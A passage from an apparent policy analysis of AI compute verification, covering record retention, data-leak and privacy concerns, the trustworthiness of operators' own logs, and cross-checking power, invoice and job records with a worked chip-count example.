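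*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, also has the operator store the evidence and the verifier store hashes. One of its sample rules would make developers commit hashes of all their checkpoints, and of the training data used between them, to at least one independent body. Most of these systems do not exist yet, and they would all have to be in place before training began. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in its brief *Verification of Frontier AI*, expects the most sophisticated on-chip methods to take a few years and suggests starting with simpler ones, such as self-reporting and cryptographically protected audit trails.

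### Whether stored data would leak

Some of these proposals would have companies store material they might otherwise delete. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that training data and customers' prompts could include medical records or classified intelligence. This data could leak from the company storing it, and storing it might conflict with data-protection law. Some AI companies currently let customers opt out of having their data stored.

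Baker and colleagues reply, among other things, that a company could store the data for only a short time, perhaps days, especially when a verifier has found nothing wrong. That would suit a verifier who checked a site continuously, but it would not help an inspector who arrived a year later, or even a week later if the company kept the data for only three days.

Data owners could store the data themselves and hand it over when asked. This would work best for large organizations, which can maintain their own logs. A hospital's records would stay with the hospital, but the retention duty would then have to apply to the hospital as well as the AI company. The proposal would exempt small data owners, who could instead state that their use complied with the rules. For a model trained mainly on text that the developer had collected, the developer would still store most of the data.

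The owner could meet a five-year duty to keep records by storing them encrypted in a secure building, perhaps in its own country. The owner would need to keep the decryption key for just as long, including through a merger or bankruptcy.

The last option is to store only a sample of the data. The operator would send the verifier hashes of all its data, the verifier would choose some at random without seeing what they represented, and the operator would keep only the matching data. This seems the most promising option for old training runs because it removes most of the data that could leak. A 1% sample of the example run's training data would take up about half a terabyte. But the verifier could not see everything that went into the model from a small sample, and repeating a stretch of training would require all the data from that stretch.

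Baker and colleagues estimate that storing customers' data for a month would add about 0.01% to the cost of processing it with a large model, so cost is not a serious objection.

The objection is also much weaker for job records, chip readings and power data, although these could still reveal commercial or military secrets. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency read the logs of some monitoring devices on site, under the facility owner's supervision, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same in data centers. The agreement could then require the operator to keep detailed records that no one may take out of the building.

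### Whether to trust the operator's own logs

Even complete records may be of limited value if the operator made all of them. Kimpson and colleagues argue that readings from inside a chip come from hardware the operator controls, so trusting them would require protected sensors and verifiable monitoring software that do not yet exist. The UN Scientific Advisory Board likewise holds that self-reporting cannot replace outside oversight. On this view, requiring operators to keep records for longer might only make a dishonest operator keep false ones for longer, unless there are also independent sensors.

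Other researchers rely less on any single record and would combine several. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* concedes that most of its methods depend on documents that an owner could falsify, but argues that each check makes cheating harder and more expensive. It proposes comparing a cloud company's job allocations, bills and usage figures for each large customer. Harack and colleagues also recommend combining tools so that one covers another's weaknesses. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would build their monitoring network from power-grid data, chip exports, patterns of cloud use and voluntary telemetry, with inspections when something looked wrong.

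Suppose the developer's job records for the example run listed only 8,000 of the 10,000 chips. The utility's 30.2 gigawatt-hours would then imply 1.75 kilowatts per chip, which is outside the plausible range of 1.2 to 1.6. If the records left out only 1,000 chips, the result would be 1.55 kilowatts, and the inspector would have no reason to object to it, but the seller's invoice for 10,000 chips would still reveal the difference. The inspector would need all three records, and two of them, the utility's and the seller's, would come from companies with no obvious reason to help the developer.

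That independence depends on who is cheating. A company would have to persuade its utility and suppliers to help it deceive its own government, but a government trying to deceive another could order all of them to help. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* assumes this worst case, in which a state and all its domestic companies work together. Records then count as independent only if someone abroad has a copy, such as a foreign chip seller, cloud company or tracker vendor. Even a foreign copy would mostly help establish how many chips there were and how many hours they ran, because outsiders' records, apart from the tracker's, contain almost nothing about what the chips were training.

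Independent sensors have the same limitation. A trusted power meter tightly limits how much work could be hidden only if the verifier can also re-run the declared work, which requires the operator's code, data and checkpoints. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports a similar result for a method that compares a chip's electrical signature with examples of permitted work. The method succeeded when the examples included every declared type of work, but when one was missing, it was unreliable and could flag permitted work.

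Independent sensors would therefore help most with future runs, where a few trusted meters would make the operator's logs much harder to falsify. Once a run has finished, the only check available is to compare records from different holders. This can reveal a large discrepancy in chips or energy, but it can't establish what a determined government trained on its own machines.

Records can also conflict when nobody has cheated. The two sets of power readings from the Summit supercomputer differed by 11%, and a faulty clock or a software error could produce a discrepancy in any of these systems. Baker and colleagues suggest asking for clarification first and starting a focused investigation only if the answer is unsatisfactory. In extreme cases, the operator might have to switch off some of its chips during the investigation. Both sides would need to agree on these steps in advance. They would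 also need to agree on a ban on deleting records once an inspector has asked about them, like the one in US export controls. Without the ban, a site that keeps chip readings for 15 days could delete the evidence before the operator had replied.
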